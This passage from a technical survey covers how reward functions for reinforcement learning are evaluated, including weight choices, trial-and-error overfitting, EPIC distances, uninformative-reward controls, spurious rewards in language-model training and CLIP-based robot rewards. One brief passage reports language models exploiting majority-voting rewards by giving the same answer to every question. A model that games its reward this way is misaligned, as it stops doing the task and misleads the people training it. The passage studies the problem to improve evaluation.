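In the simplified reward, this gives p/(1 − p) = k − 0.5 successful trips for every crash. The car also covers half a trip before it crashes, so it travels k trip lengths per collision. If a trip is 10 km long and k is 1, a car that crashes every 10 km scores the same as a parked one. For the break-even distance to be 100,000 km, k would have to be 10,000.

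None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest one, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that driver would be acceptable. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world safety is not the standard. The estimates for human drivers are rough, but the gap is large enough to allow for a lot of error.

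These weights would also distort the evaluation of a learned reward. A reward fitted to people's choices would almost certainly rank the parked car above the crash, but that ranking would count as a mistake in a comparison with any of the seven.

One defence of small collision penalties is that a large penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. The agent crashes often early in training, so it correctly learns that not moving is its best option and gets stuck there. Knox and colleagues answer that the weight can start small during training and rise to its true value as the policy improves. This seems right, since the problem is with training, not the task. The designer can change the training reward as often as necessary and keep the reference reward fixed.

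The weights listed in a reward function can also be misleading when two terms measure the same outcome. For example, a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count damage to the car, so the effective weight on damage is larger than either term's listed weight.

### Weights that suit one algorithm

A shaping weight can affect learning even when it doesn't change the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the starting value estimates, so its weight determines how wrong those estimates are. Suppose finishing is worth 1 and Q-learning moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the observed outcome at each update. If the potential near the goal is 1, the starting estimate is correct, but if a larger weight raises the potential to 100, the estimate starts at 100 and takes 44 updates to come within 1 of the right value. Estimates for states further from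 the goal take longer because they depend on this one.

Designers usually search for weights by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done so, as had 22 of the 24 practitioners surveyed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The chosen weights may suit the algorithm used in the search but work badly with others, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

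They tested this in Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water grid that Muslimani and colleagues also used, and again counted how many of 200 steps the agent spent without hunger. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. Each reward function has four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The success signal is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Raising the second number adds a bonus for having drunk.

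Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions of this kind, with ten runs for each setting. They ranked the functions by the number of steps without hunger over all of training, changed one setting, and ranked them again. They also compared four algorithms (Q-learning and three that use neural networks) on 107 reward functions written by experts.

| What changed | Kendall's tau between the two rankings |
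|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.11 means the two rankings agree on about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some reward functions that were useful with one discount factor (γ) were useless with another. In 1,000 further runs per setting, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] led to about 47 steps without hunger per episode with γ = 0.8 but only 6 with γ = 0.99. For [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], the figures were 50 with γ = 0.99 and 5 with γ = 0.5.

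The results for the discount factor mix two effects, because changing γ can change the optimal policy as well as the ease of learning. The learning rate cannot change the optimal policy, so its tau of 0.11 is better evidence of overfitting. The overfitting is probably less severe than this tau suggests, since chance differences between runs also push tau towards zero. Ranking the same functions twice under identical settings would measure the effect of chance.

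Selecting the most extreme cases also exaggerates the differences between algorithms. In the first ten runs, one expert's reward led to 46 steps without hunger per episode with the DDQN algorithm and almost none with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3, a smaller but still large difference.

### What 30 experts did

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could for the same task. The participants chose the algorithm, its settings and the four reward values. All but one shaped the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the success signal.

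The researchers then computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. One participant had submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives 0.5 for each step spent hungry but not thirsty. This reward works in the easiest layout, where the food is three steps from the water and the agent has a 73% chance of arriving before it becomes thirsty again. In the hardest layout, the walk takes nine steps and the chance is 39%, so the optimal policy is to stay at the water and collect 0.5 per step.

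Most of the experts (83%) chose values at some point by judging how good each situation was. They gave the highest value to being neither hungry nor thirsty, and an intermediate value to being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both. But an agent adds up its rewards, so a modest reward it can collect at every step may total more than a large one it has to walk to. Only 30% of the experts mentioned this.

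Booth and colleagues looked at 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, and report that 15 of them had overfitted it. This figure is less convincing than the others. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if a reward the same expert had rejected did better by an average of four or more steps per episode with at least one of three standard algorithms. With several rejected rewards and three algorithms, there were many chances to find such a case. The test also left out the expert's own algorithm settings, so some experts may have picked a worse reward without overfitting it.

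One participant tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which led to about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which led to almost none. Divided by 100, the second reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first, so much of the failure was probably due to scale, which doesn't affect the optimal policy.

The researchers recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. In an evaluation, the first definition is the reference for judging a learned reward, and the second is only a training baseline. Many benchmarks provide a single dense reward for both purposes.

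### Two versions of the Meta-World reward

Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, has had two sets of dense rewards. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) reports that the second set (V2) at some point overwrote the first (V1), and that later papers compared results obtained with different versions. Both versions use success rate as the score, so the reward version affects only training.

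McLean and colleagues retrained Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE, three methods that learn many tasks with one policy. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first column lists the results that the MOORE paper printed side by side, with the reward version used for each.

| Method | Printed, 10 tasks | V1, 10 tasks | V2, 10 tasks | V1, 50 tasks | V2, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
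| Soft Modularization | 71.8 (V1) | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 85.4 (V2) | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 88.7 (V2) | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

In the printed comparison, Soft Modularization was 17 points behind MOORE on ten tasks. When both used the same reward, it was ten points ahead under V1 and roughly level under V2. The old ranking came from mixing versions. PaCo was last under both versions, but it trailed Soft Modularization by 45 points with one reward and 11 with the other. (An appendix gives MOORE's result on 50 tasks under V2 as 72.0, which would put it clearly first there.)

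The V1 reward for picking up an object and placing it reaches about 1,200 per step, while V2 rewards stay between 0 and 10 on every task. All three methods build on an algorithm that estimates the value of actions, and these estimates are hard to learn when one task's rewards are a hundred times larger than another's. In a simpler method of the same family, the estimation errors were much smaller under V2. By contrast, the version made no significant difference to MAML, a policy gradient method that learns to adapt to new tasks.

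The designers changed how they wrote the rewards as well as their scale. They had made most V1 rewards by removing steps from a single pick-and-place reward, and on some tasks optimising the resulting reward never led to a high success rate. They wrote V2 with the policy gradient algorithm PPO in mind, adding terms to a task's reward until PPO learned the task well enough. PPO eventually reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. V2 is probably the better set of rewards, but this process could have favoured PPO over other algorithms in the way Booth and colleagues describe.

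These differences affect how a learned reward compares with its baseline. Suppose PaCo reaches a 50% success rate on the ten tasks when trained on a learned reward. That is 1.9 times the V1 baseline and 0.68 times the V2 baseline, so the learned reward would clearly beat V1 but fall well short of V2.

### A perfect success detector with a poor score

Comparing the rewards directly avoids training, but w affects this too. Suppose success and the extra term are independent across the sampled transitions, with standard deviations σ_S and σ_D. A learned reward that captures success perfectly and ignores the extra term has a correlation with R of

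σ_S / √(σ_S² + w²σ_D²)

If 1% of the steps are successes, σ_S is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1. With σ_D = 0.5 and w = 1, the correlation is about 0.20. The table compares this learned reward with one that contains only the extra term and no information about success. It also gives the Pearson distances, which are about 0.71 at zero correlation.

| w | Success only: correlation | Success only: distance | Extra term only: correlation | Extra term only: distance |
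|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

At w = 1, the perfect success detector has a correlation of only 0.20 with the reference, while the reward that cannot recognise success scores very well. Their ranking reverses when w falls below σ_S/σ_D, or about 0.2. The scores also depend on the coverage distribution. If 10% of the sampled steps were successes, the detector's correlation at w = 1 would rise to 0.51 without any change to either reward.

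A low score is fair if the extra term penalizes energy use that the designer wants to keep down, because the detector then misses part of the task. If the term is there only to help the agent learn, the low score doesn't reflect the detector's quality.

### Which weights EPIC removes

EPIC removes some of these weights but not all of them. Its canonical form is linear, so

C(success + w · extra) = C(success) + w · C(extra)

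If the extra term has the potential form, C(extra) is zero, so w drops out regardless of its size. The relative weights of all other terms remain.

Gleave and colleagues wrote a sparse and a shaped reward for reaching the centre of the line in PointMass, each with and without a penalty on the square of the acceleration. EPIC correctly treated the sparse and shaped rewards as equivalent, both when they each had the penalty and when neither did. The penalty is not a potential term, so adding it to only one of two rewards changes the distance between them.

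EPIC can treat two similar-looking shaping terms differently. It removes a reward for the discounted change in distance to the goal, because that is a potential term. A per-step penalty equal to the distance itself is not a potential term, so EPIC subtracts only its average.

Keeping these weights is correct in principle, because terms without the potential form can change the optimal policy. But the distance doesn't show whether it has changed. With the standard deviations above, raising w from 0.009 to 0.011 increases the success detector's distance from 0.023 to 0.028. In the example of the agent near the goal, the same increase changes the policy from always finishing to never finishing.

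### Repeating the comparison over a range of weights

A researcher can find out whether a ranking of reward learners depends on the benchmark's weights by varying them.

1. List the terms of the reference and set aside those with the potential form. Their weights matter for training baselines but not for EPIC.
2. Before looking at any results, choose a range for each of the other weights, for example from a tenth of the benchmark's value to ten times that value, plus zero.
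3. At each weight, check that the reference still describes the task. In a small environment, compute the optimal policy and its success rate. In a larger one, compare the returns of a few trajectories whose order is obvious, such as the crash and the parked car.
4. Recompute each learned reward's agreement with the reference.
5. Report the weights at which two reward learners change places, and whether the reference still describes the task there.

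The fourth step needs little computation. For a learned reward L, success S and extra term D, the correlation at any weight is

ρ(w) = [cov(L, S) + w · cov(L, D)] / [σ_L √(σ_S² + 2w · cov(S, D) + w²σ_D²)]

and one sample of transitions provides every number in it. For EPIC, the same formula applies to the canonical forms. Returns are also sums of the separate terms, so saved trajectories are enough to recompute a rank correlation, or the reference return of a policy trained on a learned reward. Only the baseline policies, which train on the reference itself, require new runs.

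Suppose learned reward A has a correlation of 0.9 with success and 0.1 with the extra term, while B has correlations of 0.6 and 0.7 with them. With the same standard deviations as before, their correlations with the reference are as follows.

| w | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

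A leads when w is below about 0.1, and B leads when it is above. If step 3 shows that the optimal policy stops finishing the task at w = 0.01, only smaller weights are relevant, and A is the better match at all of them. If the extra term reflects a real downside and any weight from 0.03 to 0.3 would be reasonable, the benchmark cannot determine which is better. The designer must first choose the weight, perhaps by asking people how much of one outcome they would give up for another.

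In benchmarks with a simulated teacher, w also affects the teacher's answers. An evaluator can keep the learned rewards fixed while varying w, which tests only the scoring, or generate new answers and fit new rewards at each weight, which also tests the learning methods. The second option takes much more computation, but it is the right test for a claim that one method is generally better than another. A method might do well at w = 1 only because the shaping term gives the teacher a clear preference between clips in which the agent never succeeds.

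When the reference has many terms, varying one weight at a time can miss combinations that matter. An alternative is to draw perhaps 100 random sets of weights from the chosen ranges, discard those that fail step 3, and report how often each method comes first. If A leads in 97 of the remaining sets, the choice of weights hardly matters for that comparison. Neither approach can reveal a term that the reference lacks. For example, a driving reward with no term for passenger comfort ignores hard braking however its other weights are set.

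## Can the benchmark tell a good reward from a bad one?

Rollout evaluation assumes that a bad reward leads to a bad policy. If a policy trained on a useless reward also scores well, a high score for a learned reward is no evidence in its favour. Researchers can test this assumption with a negative control, an uninformative reward (such as a constant or random one) that goes through the same training and scoring as the learned reward. On several popular benchmarks, policies trained on such controls score about as well as policies trained on the reference reward.

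### Constant rewards on recorded data

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this test on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline training. They had a method for learning a reward from preferences between recorded clips and wanted datasets on which the reward mattered. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained new policies. The table gives returns under the true reward for one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three seeds. In the Hopper and HalfCheetah dataset names, the second word describes the policy that collected the data.

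| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20.0% |
| Traffic merging, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 57.7% |
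| Maze2D, medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86.3% |

Degradation compares the true reward with the other three columns:

degradation = (true − best of the three) / (true − worst of the three)

and counts as zero if the true reward does worse than the best of them. Shin and colleagues set a cut-off of 20% and kept five of 17 datasets for their main tests. The selection is rough. One of the five, HalfCheetah random, sits exactly on the cut-off, and three seeds leave a lot of room for chance. (For one kitchen dataset they print a degradation of 16.7% although the constant reward beat the true one, which should give zero.)

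AWR imitates the recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that led to better returns than usual. The weight is exp(A/β), where β is a setting and A is the advantage, meaning the return after the action minus the average return from that state. If all rewards are zero, A is always zero and every weight is 1, so AWR copies the data. This is behavioural cloning, and it produces an expert policy when the data comes from an expert.

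A constant reward has the same effect as a zero reward if all episodes have the same length. If some end early, a positive constant gives more weight to actions from longer episodes. In Hopper, an episode ends when the one-legged robot falls, so long episodes are good ones and the constant reward contains useful information. The results fit this explanation. The constant reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, but neither was consistently better on HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length.

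A learned reward's score should be compared with the scores of the zero and constant rewards. Shin and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which clips to ask about, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100. On HalfCheetah medium, the learned rewards scored between 94 and 103, but on the same scale the zero reward scores 95 and the constant reward 97. The scores do measure what the method learned on the medium maze, where the learned rewards scored between 44 and 86 and both controls fell below 0.

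### Why staying inside the data can be enough

Copying good data doesn't explain every case, because policies trained on wrong rewards sometimes do much better than the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents to find out why. They used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the true reward with its sign flipped. They attribute the agents' success to a property of the algorithms combined with a property of the data.

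1. A dataset covers only some states and actions. An offline algorithm cannot try the others, so many algorithms are pessimistic and assign low values to whatever the data lacks.
2. These low values spread backwards. If an action is in the data but leads to a state from which the agent will soon have to leave the data, its value also falls. The agent therefore learns to stay within the data for as long as possible.
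3. The way people collect data determines which policies can stay within it. When a robot falls, the recording stops, so the only way to remain within the data is not to fall.
4. If all the policies that remain are good at the task, the reward hardly matters, because it can only choose among them.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the lowest possible return is −100. A pessimistic algorithm might assign that value to leaving the data. If all rewards are zero, staying within the data forever is worth 0, and leaving after 50 steps is worth −100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about −61. The agent therefore stays, even though the reward gives it no reason to. If a sign-flipped reward gives −0.5 at every step, the agent still stays, because staying is worth −50 and leaving after 50 steps is worth about −80. An agent that learns by trial and error would instead learn to fall quickly under this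 reward, because falling ends the negative rewards.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising return under the given rewards while staying within the data. If every good solution to that problem is close to optimal under the true reward, so is the resulting policy. This condition holds when an optimal expert collected the data, because only the expert's behaviour stays within it, and also when longer recordings come from better behaviour. Offline training can therefore succeed because the reward is right or because the data is favourable, and a high score doesn't show which.

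The next table gives some of their results for ATAC and CQL, two pessimistic algorithms, averaged over ten seeds. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Sign-flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random, ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
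| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium, CQL | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |

On Hopper medium, all three wrong rewards beat the true one. Policies trained on them stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 in the data. Behavioural cloning scored only 53.3, because it copies each recorded action without considering whether a fall will follow. The true reward did far better on the medium-replay data, which came from many different policies, so a policy can stay close to the data and still perform well or badly. The true reward also had a clear lead on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

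The second column of scores is needed because, before training on the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which Hopper and Walker2d fall. Otherwise the data would contain an end state after each fall, and an agent could stay within the data by falling. On Hopper random, the deletion alone raised the true reward's score from 5.6 to 18.8, so most of the apparent advantage of the zero and random rewards comes from the deletion. On Walker2d medium, the deletion made CQL fail even with the true reward, so its failure with the wrong rewards is not evidence that this dataset can detect them.

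For each dataset and each reward, including the wrong ones, Li and colleagues tried up to four degrees of pessimism, chose the one that gave the best score under the true reward, and then ran ten new seeds. Their results show how well an uninformative reward can do with good settings, so they are the right comparison for a learned reward whose settings also depended on the true reward.

They propose a score for how favourable a dataset is:

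bias = best possible return / (best possible return − return from the worst of the three wrong rewards)

A dataset has a bias of 1 if the worst control scores 0 on it. If 100 is the best possible score, ATAC's results give a bias of about 12 for Hopper medium and about 1.9 for Hopper medium-replay. Bias also depends on the algorithm, although Li and colleagues call it a property of the data. On a door-opening task from Meta-World, CQL succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and at most 12% with a wrong one. With a different network, it succeeded 47% of the time with the true reward and 38% with the sign-flipped one.

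### When the sign of the reward gives the task away

Episode length can also reveal the task to an agent that learns by trial and error. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced this problem to the reward formulas used in adversarial imitation. Two common formulas are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative, where D is the classifier's probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert. With either formula, the agent implicitly receives zero reward after an episode ends.

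Suppose a classifier has learned nothing and outputs D = 0.5 everywhere. The first formula then gives a reward of about +0.69 for every step, and the second about −0.69. Neither reward contains any information about the expert, yet a walking robot trained with the positive one learns to stay on its feet, because it stops collecting reward when it falls, and a robot in a maze trained with the negative one learns to reach the exit quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that the positive formula has worked well in environments that need a survival bonus, and that researchers often use a negative one for tasks with a penalty per step. A researcher who picks the formula to suit the task is giving the agent information about the task that was not learned from the expert.

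A reward with the wrong sign can also make the agent fail even when the classifier is perfect. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers a classifier that gives a fixed positive reward R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other. Suppose the expert reaches the goal in ten steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Copying the expert gives a return of about 9.6R. If the agent can instead take one correct step, go back and repeat this forever, it collects R on every other step for a return of about 50R, so it never reaches the goal.

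Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to add an absorbing state after the end of each episode and learn its reward too. As *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains, the final step's return then becomes

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γᵗ⁻ᵀ r(absorbing state), summed over all t > T

With the uninformative classifier, every step before and after the episode ends now earns a reward of 0.69, so every episode has the same return of 69 and the agent has no reason to prolong or shorten it. However, the environment needs extra code and its episodes become infinitely long.

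The two EarlyTerm tasks of Freire and colleagues exposed this bias in adversarial methods and a different fault in preference learning. The tested implementation of preference learning compared clips of equal length. Every step in these tasks has the same reward, so all comparisons were ties and the network's reward stayed at its random starting values. Some runs reached expert performance anyway, and others did no better than random. A researcher who ran only a few seeds on one of the tasks might have reported a success.

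Another solution is to give all episodes the same length. Shin and colleagues did this with CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Their episodes always last 200 steps, even if the pole drops or the cart leaves the track. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random behaviour and used preferences to teach three tasks from the same recordings: balancing the pole, swinging it clockwise and swinging it anticlockwise.

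| Task | Steps per episode in the data | Steps per episode after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Swinging clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Swinging anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

Using the same data for all three tasks provides a control. A policy that ignored the reward would behave the same way in each task, so it could not meet goals that require swinging the pole in opposite directions. Conflicting goals on shared data are therefore a better test than a single goal that the data already favours.

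### Random rewards in language-model training

A similar problem appeared in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards a language model for each correct final answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) replaced these rewards with random ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty reward programs, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points. Training with correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so the gain from random rewards was about 74% as large. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

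The result is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. In the usual algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards are coin tosses, a wrong answer is as likely as a right one to have a positive advantage.

Shao and colleagues' explanation involves clipping, a rule that stops an update once the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72 before clipping applies. Its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops a rise. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the limits are 0.008 and 0.012, so clipping can stop a change in either direction. Random updates therefore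 tend to strengthen what the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style that resembles code, and if this habit leads to correct answers, strengthening it raises accuracy.

Other researchers blame contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over tokens.

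The two explanations are compatible. Contamination would explain why the model has correct answers to recover, and clipping would explain how noise could help recover them. But *Checking the Checkers* describes work that found the clipping effect too small to provide a learning signal and found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the models' strength. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and the review leaves the question open.

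Experiments from 2026 make it less likely that this is peculiar to one model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained a version of OLMo-2 for 500 steps with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens, either with or without a preceding instruction to solve a maths problem. Final accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and the same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, the instruction must have made the difference. The proposed explanation is that the instruction elicits useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. The starting model also matters, since two versions of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers and random rewards.

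Uninformative rewards can also help without any training. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), a model receives messages about its earlier attempts and tries again. The normal messages reward agreement with the majority of its answers. With spurious messages, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than with the normal ones but better than the plain model. Clipping cannot be the cause, because the model's weights don't change. The model probably improves because it gets another attempt, and because on questions it always gets wrong, a message saying it was wrong is true even if it was not based on the correct answer.

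### How researchers run a ground-truth baseline in 2026

Because random rewards have succeeded, methods that train without correct answers need stronger evidence. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that derive rewards from the model's own answers. Majority voting, for instance, rewards an answer that matches the most common one in its group. Models can exploit this by giving the same answer to every question. Ye and colleagues' method, OM-GRPO, also rewards an answer according to how common it is, but trains the model only on the reasoning before the answer.

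Their baseline trains on the same 7,500 problems and rewards correct answers. They ran it on three models and tested each on nine benchmarks, with 95% intervals. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The entropy and self-certainty methods reward the model for being confident, whether or not it is right.

| Training reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
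| None (before training) | 49.2 | 1.7 | 29.5 |
| Correct answers | 75.1 | 11.3 | 43.9 |
| OM-GRPO | 75.0 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Majority voting | 71.0 | 4.2 | 41.4 |
| Entropy | 73.2 | 8.3 | 41.2 |
| Self-certainty | 72.5 | 9.0 | 41.0 |

On MATH-500, every method achieved at least 84% of the gain from correct answers. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, majority voting achieved only 26% and OM-GRPO 72%. The AIME scores are less precise, with intervals of about two points either way, but they separate the rewards much better. A result that appears only on tests older than the model is weak evidence that a reward is good.

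The baseline also shows when a model gains too little from training for a comparison of rewards to work. Training with correct answers raised the average for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 3.5 points, and on MATH-500 the intervals before and after training overlap. OM-GRPO came within 0.3 points of the baseline's average on this model, but that is much weaker evidence for its reward than coming within 0.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B, where correct answers raised the average by 14 points.

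Ye and colleagues also trained for ten epochs and plotted accuracy throughout. Accuracy with majority voting eventually fell to almost zero, while accuracy with OM-GRPO stayed close to the baseline. For methods that collapsed, the main results use the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. This gives the methods compared with OM-GRPO an advantage, because choosing that checkpoint requires correct answers.

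Their main comparison has no run with a random reward, so it does not show how much of the 14-point gain would have come from training on any reward. OM-GRPO also gives a point for using a machine-readable answer format. Some of the untrained model's errors may be answers in the wrong format, so a run that rewarded only the format would be another useful control.

### Choosing controls and discarding tasks

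Different controls detect different faults in a benchmark.

| Control | Likely explanation if it scores well |
|---|---|
| Zero at every step | The data or the training algorithm already leads to good behaviour |
| +1 at every step, and −1 in a separate run | Episode length gives the task away |
| A new random number for each step or answer | Training strengthens what the policy already tends to do |
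| The reference with its sign flipped | The data leaves little room for bad behaviour |

The choice of control also depends on the algorithm. In GRPO, a constant reward makes every advantage zero, so the reward causes no update and the run only measures the model's starting accuracy. A random reward is a more informative control in that case. Controls should get the same tuning as the learned reward.

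With the controls in place, researchers can express a learned reward's score as a share of the gap between control and reference, much as Eureka's score does with the sparse and human rewards:

share = (learned − best control) / (reference − best control)

On the medium maze, the best learned reward of Shin and colleagues has a share of about 0.88. On HalfCheetah medium, the gap is only 112 points of return out of about 4,100, and their learned rewards have shares between −1.2 and 2.2. These shares mostly reflect chance. A task should stay in the comparison only if its gap is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. The raw scores of excluded tasks should still appear in an appendix.

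Researchers should repeat this selection for each training algorithm, because a gap can vanish either when the control does well or when the algorithm uses the true reward poorly. HalfCheetah medium failed the test with AWR, but CQL scored 57 with the true reward and 43 with the controls. Researchers should also choose tasks with one set of seeds and report results with another, so that lucky runs don't affect which tasks are kept.

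Small diagnostic tasks are easy to add to a benchmark. Freire and colleagues designed each task in DERAIL to test one ability as simply as possible, and the full set to cover a wide range of abilities. In one task, InitShift, the expert starts at the root of a small tree and always turns right. The learner starts further down, where turning left is best. Methods that had learned from demonstrations to reward turning right did worse than random, while preference learning, which can compare what happens at the new starting point, solved the task easily.

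Behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, is a useful control for the benchmark's tasks. It came close to expert performance on several of them, including one with noisy observations, so a good score on those tasks does not require a good reward. It did about as badly as a random policy at sorting a list and at following a curve.

The tasks can also show what a change to a method improves and what it harms. Freire and colleagues added an exploration bonus to preference learning. The bonus helped on a task where the agent has to find one long path without a wrong turn, but scores were poor on two tasks with very many states, possibly because the agent explored too much. On a single large benchmark, these effects could have cancelled out.

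## Testing vision-based rewards for robots

A robot in a kitchen usually has only camera images and an instruction, so researchers use image and video models to compute rewards. They test many of these models in simulators, which supply a dense reward and a success label for comparison.

### CLIP similarity and a goal indicator

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) computes rewards with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP turns each image and each text into a vector. The reward for a state is the cosine of the angle between the vector for its image and the vector for a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

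The researchers began with two classic tasks with known rewards. In CartPole, they removed the rule that ends an episode when the pole drops, because with that rule any positive reward would have solved the task. Policies trained on CLIP rewards then succeeded every time. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach a peak, training worked only after they gave the car and the mountain more realistic textures.

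Their main tasks were eight poses of a simulated humanoid, and only standing up had a reference reward. One researcher therefore watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. Five poses had a 100% success rate, hands on hips had 64%, and standing on one leg and crossing the arms each had 0%. The researchers chose each policy checkpoint by its CLIP reward, which a user without a reference reward could also do.

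Watching so many episodes for every version of a reward takes time, so Rocamonde and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between CLIP's rewards and human labels, 1 for an image of the goal pose and 0 for any other. This is easy to compute because both rewards depend only on the next state. If m is the average reward over all states, the canonical form becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s′) + γm − m − γm = R(s′) − m

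Correlation ignores the constant m, so the EPIC distance is simply the Pearson distance between the raw rewards. When one of the rewards is a goal indicator, the correlation also has a simple form:

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

Here p is the share of goal images, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average CLIP rewards of goal images and other images, and σ is the standard deviation of the CLIP reward over all images. The distance therefore measures how well CLIP separates the two groups, but it also depends on p. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.26, σ is 0.03 and half the images show the goal, the correlation is 0.67 and the distance is 0.41. If only a tenth of the images showed the goal, with the same spread within each group, the distance would be 0.51 for the same CLIP reward.

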